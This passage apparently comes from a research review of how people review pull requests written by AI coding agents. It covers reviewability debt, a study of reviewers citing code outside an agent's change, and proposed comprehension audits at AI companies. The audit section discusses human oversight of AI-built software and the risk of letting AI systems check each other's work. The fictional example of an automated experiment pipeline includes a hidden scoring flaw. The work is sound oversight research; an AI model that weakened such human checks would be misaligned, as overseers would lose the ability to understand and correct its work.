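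This extra checking takes time, and 78% of respondents said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. An agent can write a change in minutes, but if the person submitting it can't explain it, the reviewer has to work out its purpose. Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work "reviewability debt". Respondents return some of this work to submitters by postponing the review. Their most common reasons were a vague AI-generated description (65%), a very large, undivided change (51%) and missing tests for changed behavior (51%). Respondents also postponed changes to unfamiliar code that came without context or a rationale (46%).

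Contributors who are still learning may also learn less from reviews. Of the 195 people who gave a usable answer about communication, 28% described a more direct, checklist-like tone with less teaching. A newcomer who wrote most of a change herself could get the same kind of feedback if the reviewer suspects an agent wrote it.

People may review code differently from how they say they do. In the GitHub records that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers approved agent pull requests about 10 points more often than human ones by June 2025. The survey reached different people, though, and many of them may be stricter than the average reviewer. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect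 revisions when the code was complex. Keeping changes simple may therefore help reviewers catch bugs more than labeling changes as AI-written does.

### Pointing to code outside the change

A reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't tell whether the agent overlooked something elsewhere. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined whether reviewers point to code outside the change more often in larger repositories. It analyzed 92,042 comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, from December 2024 to September 2026.

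A program picked out the file paths, links and function names in each comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. A comment counted if at least one of these matched something in a file that the pull request hadn't changed. In one case, an agent had edited swapParent.ts, and the reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in a file the agent hadn't edited.

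Larger repositories contain more names, so they produce more accidental matches. To estimate how many, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size. There, 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched by accident, far below the 6.5% that matched in the right repository.

The odds that a comment was classed as pointing outside the change were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59). If 6.5% of comments in one repository point outside the change, the expected share in a repository ten times as large is about 8.6%. Most of the increase was between small and mid-sized repositories. The odds ratio for a tenfold increase was 1.67 below 1,500 code files and 0.97 above that. The interval for the larger repositories was 0.67 to 1.41, which is consistent with either a rise or a fall. The dividing line was chosen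 after the results were seen, but a curve fitted without it also flattens as repositories get larger.

Human-written pull requests in the same repositories followed almost the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 1.41 compared with 1.40 for agents. The main comparison, which also adjusted for differences between repositories, found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared in some other reasonable analyses. The study therefore gives little support for the idea that corrections rose faster for agents than for people as repositories grew, as they should have if agents lost track of distant code much more often. However, more than half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that developers had opened under their own accounts, and those developers may have already supplied the missing context.

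The study is the most direct evidence here on repository size and human review, but it measures what reviewers mention rather than what they need to check. Larger repositories have more existing functions to recommend, which could explain the rise even if reviewers understood every change equally well. A reviewer who opens the tax module and finds no problem may leave no comment, just like one who never thinks to look there. The study also compares different repositories rather than following one as it grows.

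Measurement error is another problem. In a sample of 600 comments, the program was right about 80% of the comments it flagged but found only 44% of the real references. It found 59% of the references in comments on agents' pull requests, which would put the true share nearer 9% than 6.5%. It may miss more in larger repositories, because it ignores function names defined in more than five files. A simpler model that corrected for such errors gave an odds ratio of 1.22, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.69, so the rise is no longer certain.

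Farrag also checked whether context files such as AGENTS.md made a difference. The size effect was 1.04 times as strong in repositories that had one, but the interval of 0.78 to 1.39 is too wide to show whether the files help. Most comments that referred to code outside the change named a specific function or class, which a general context file is unlikely to mention.

### Testing whether people understand the code

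An approval doesn't show that anyone understood the change. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where agents write much of the code used to develop new models.

The auditors choose a substantial contribution, such as an experiment or a new training method, and study its code and history without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The team can use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to analyze it or answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its decisions. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until someone can explain what the team could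 not. The team can appeal.

A fictional example in the proposal shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built a program that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team's leader explains the design well and says the program excludes unfinished runs from the ranking. The auditor asks to see this in the code, but the program actually fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody on the team knows whether one has. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every pull request.

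Auditors wouldn't have to examine everything to find a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Seventeen random audits find at least one failure 99% of the time if the failure rate is 25%, but only 58% of the time if it is 5%. At the lower rate, reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore show that a company is generally losing its understanding of its code, but they could easily miss one dangerous gap. Auditors would have to choose cases by risk to find a gap like that.

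The proposal requires teams to explain only the software, experiments and decisions around a large AI model, not the model's internal causes, so teams can comply even if nobody fully understands how such models work. Because teams might study just before the meeting, the notice is short and auditors look for evidence that someone understood the work when the team approved it.

Independence is harder to guarantee. An auditor who depends on a company for income or access has a reason not to fail it, and companies competing to release models may weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits by firms the company can't choose, which would require regulation. They also want to protect employees from punishment, but a failed audit could delay a release, and people may still look for someone to blame.

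Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody has shown it is safe to let AI systems check each other's work without human understanding, as some researchers would prefer. The tests of review agents in the previous section support their caution, since even the best agent missed many known bugs.

Nobody has tried the audits yet, so it isn't known whether different auditors would agree or whether the process would prevent failures. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good judgment. In a second fictional example, an engineer can't justify leaving out an unusual test result, but he passes because he understands what he did and admits the weakness.

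A proposed pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 50 hours per audit, which is far too much for an ordinary pull request. But a reviewer at the accounting company could ask the developer to say, without consulting the agent, which other parts of the program call the date function.
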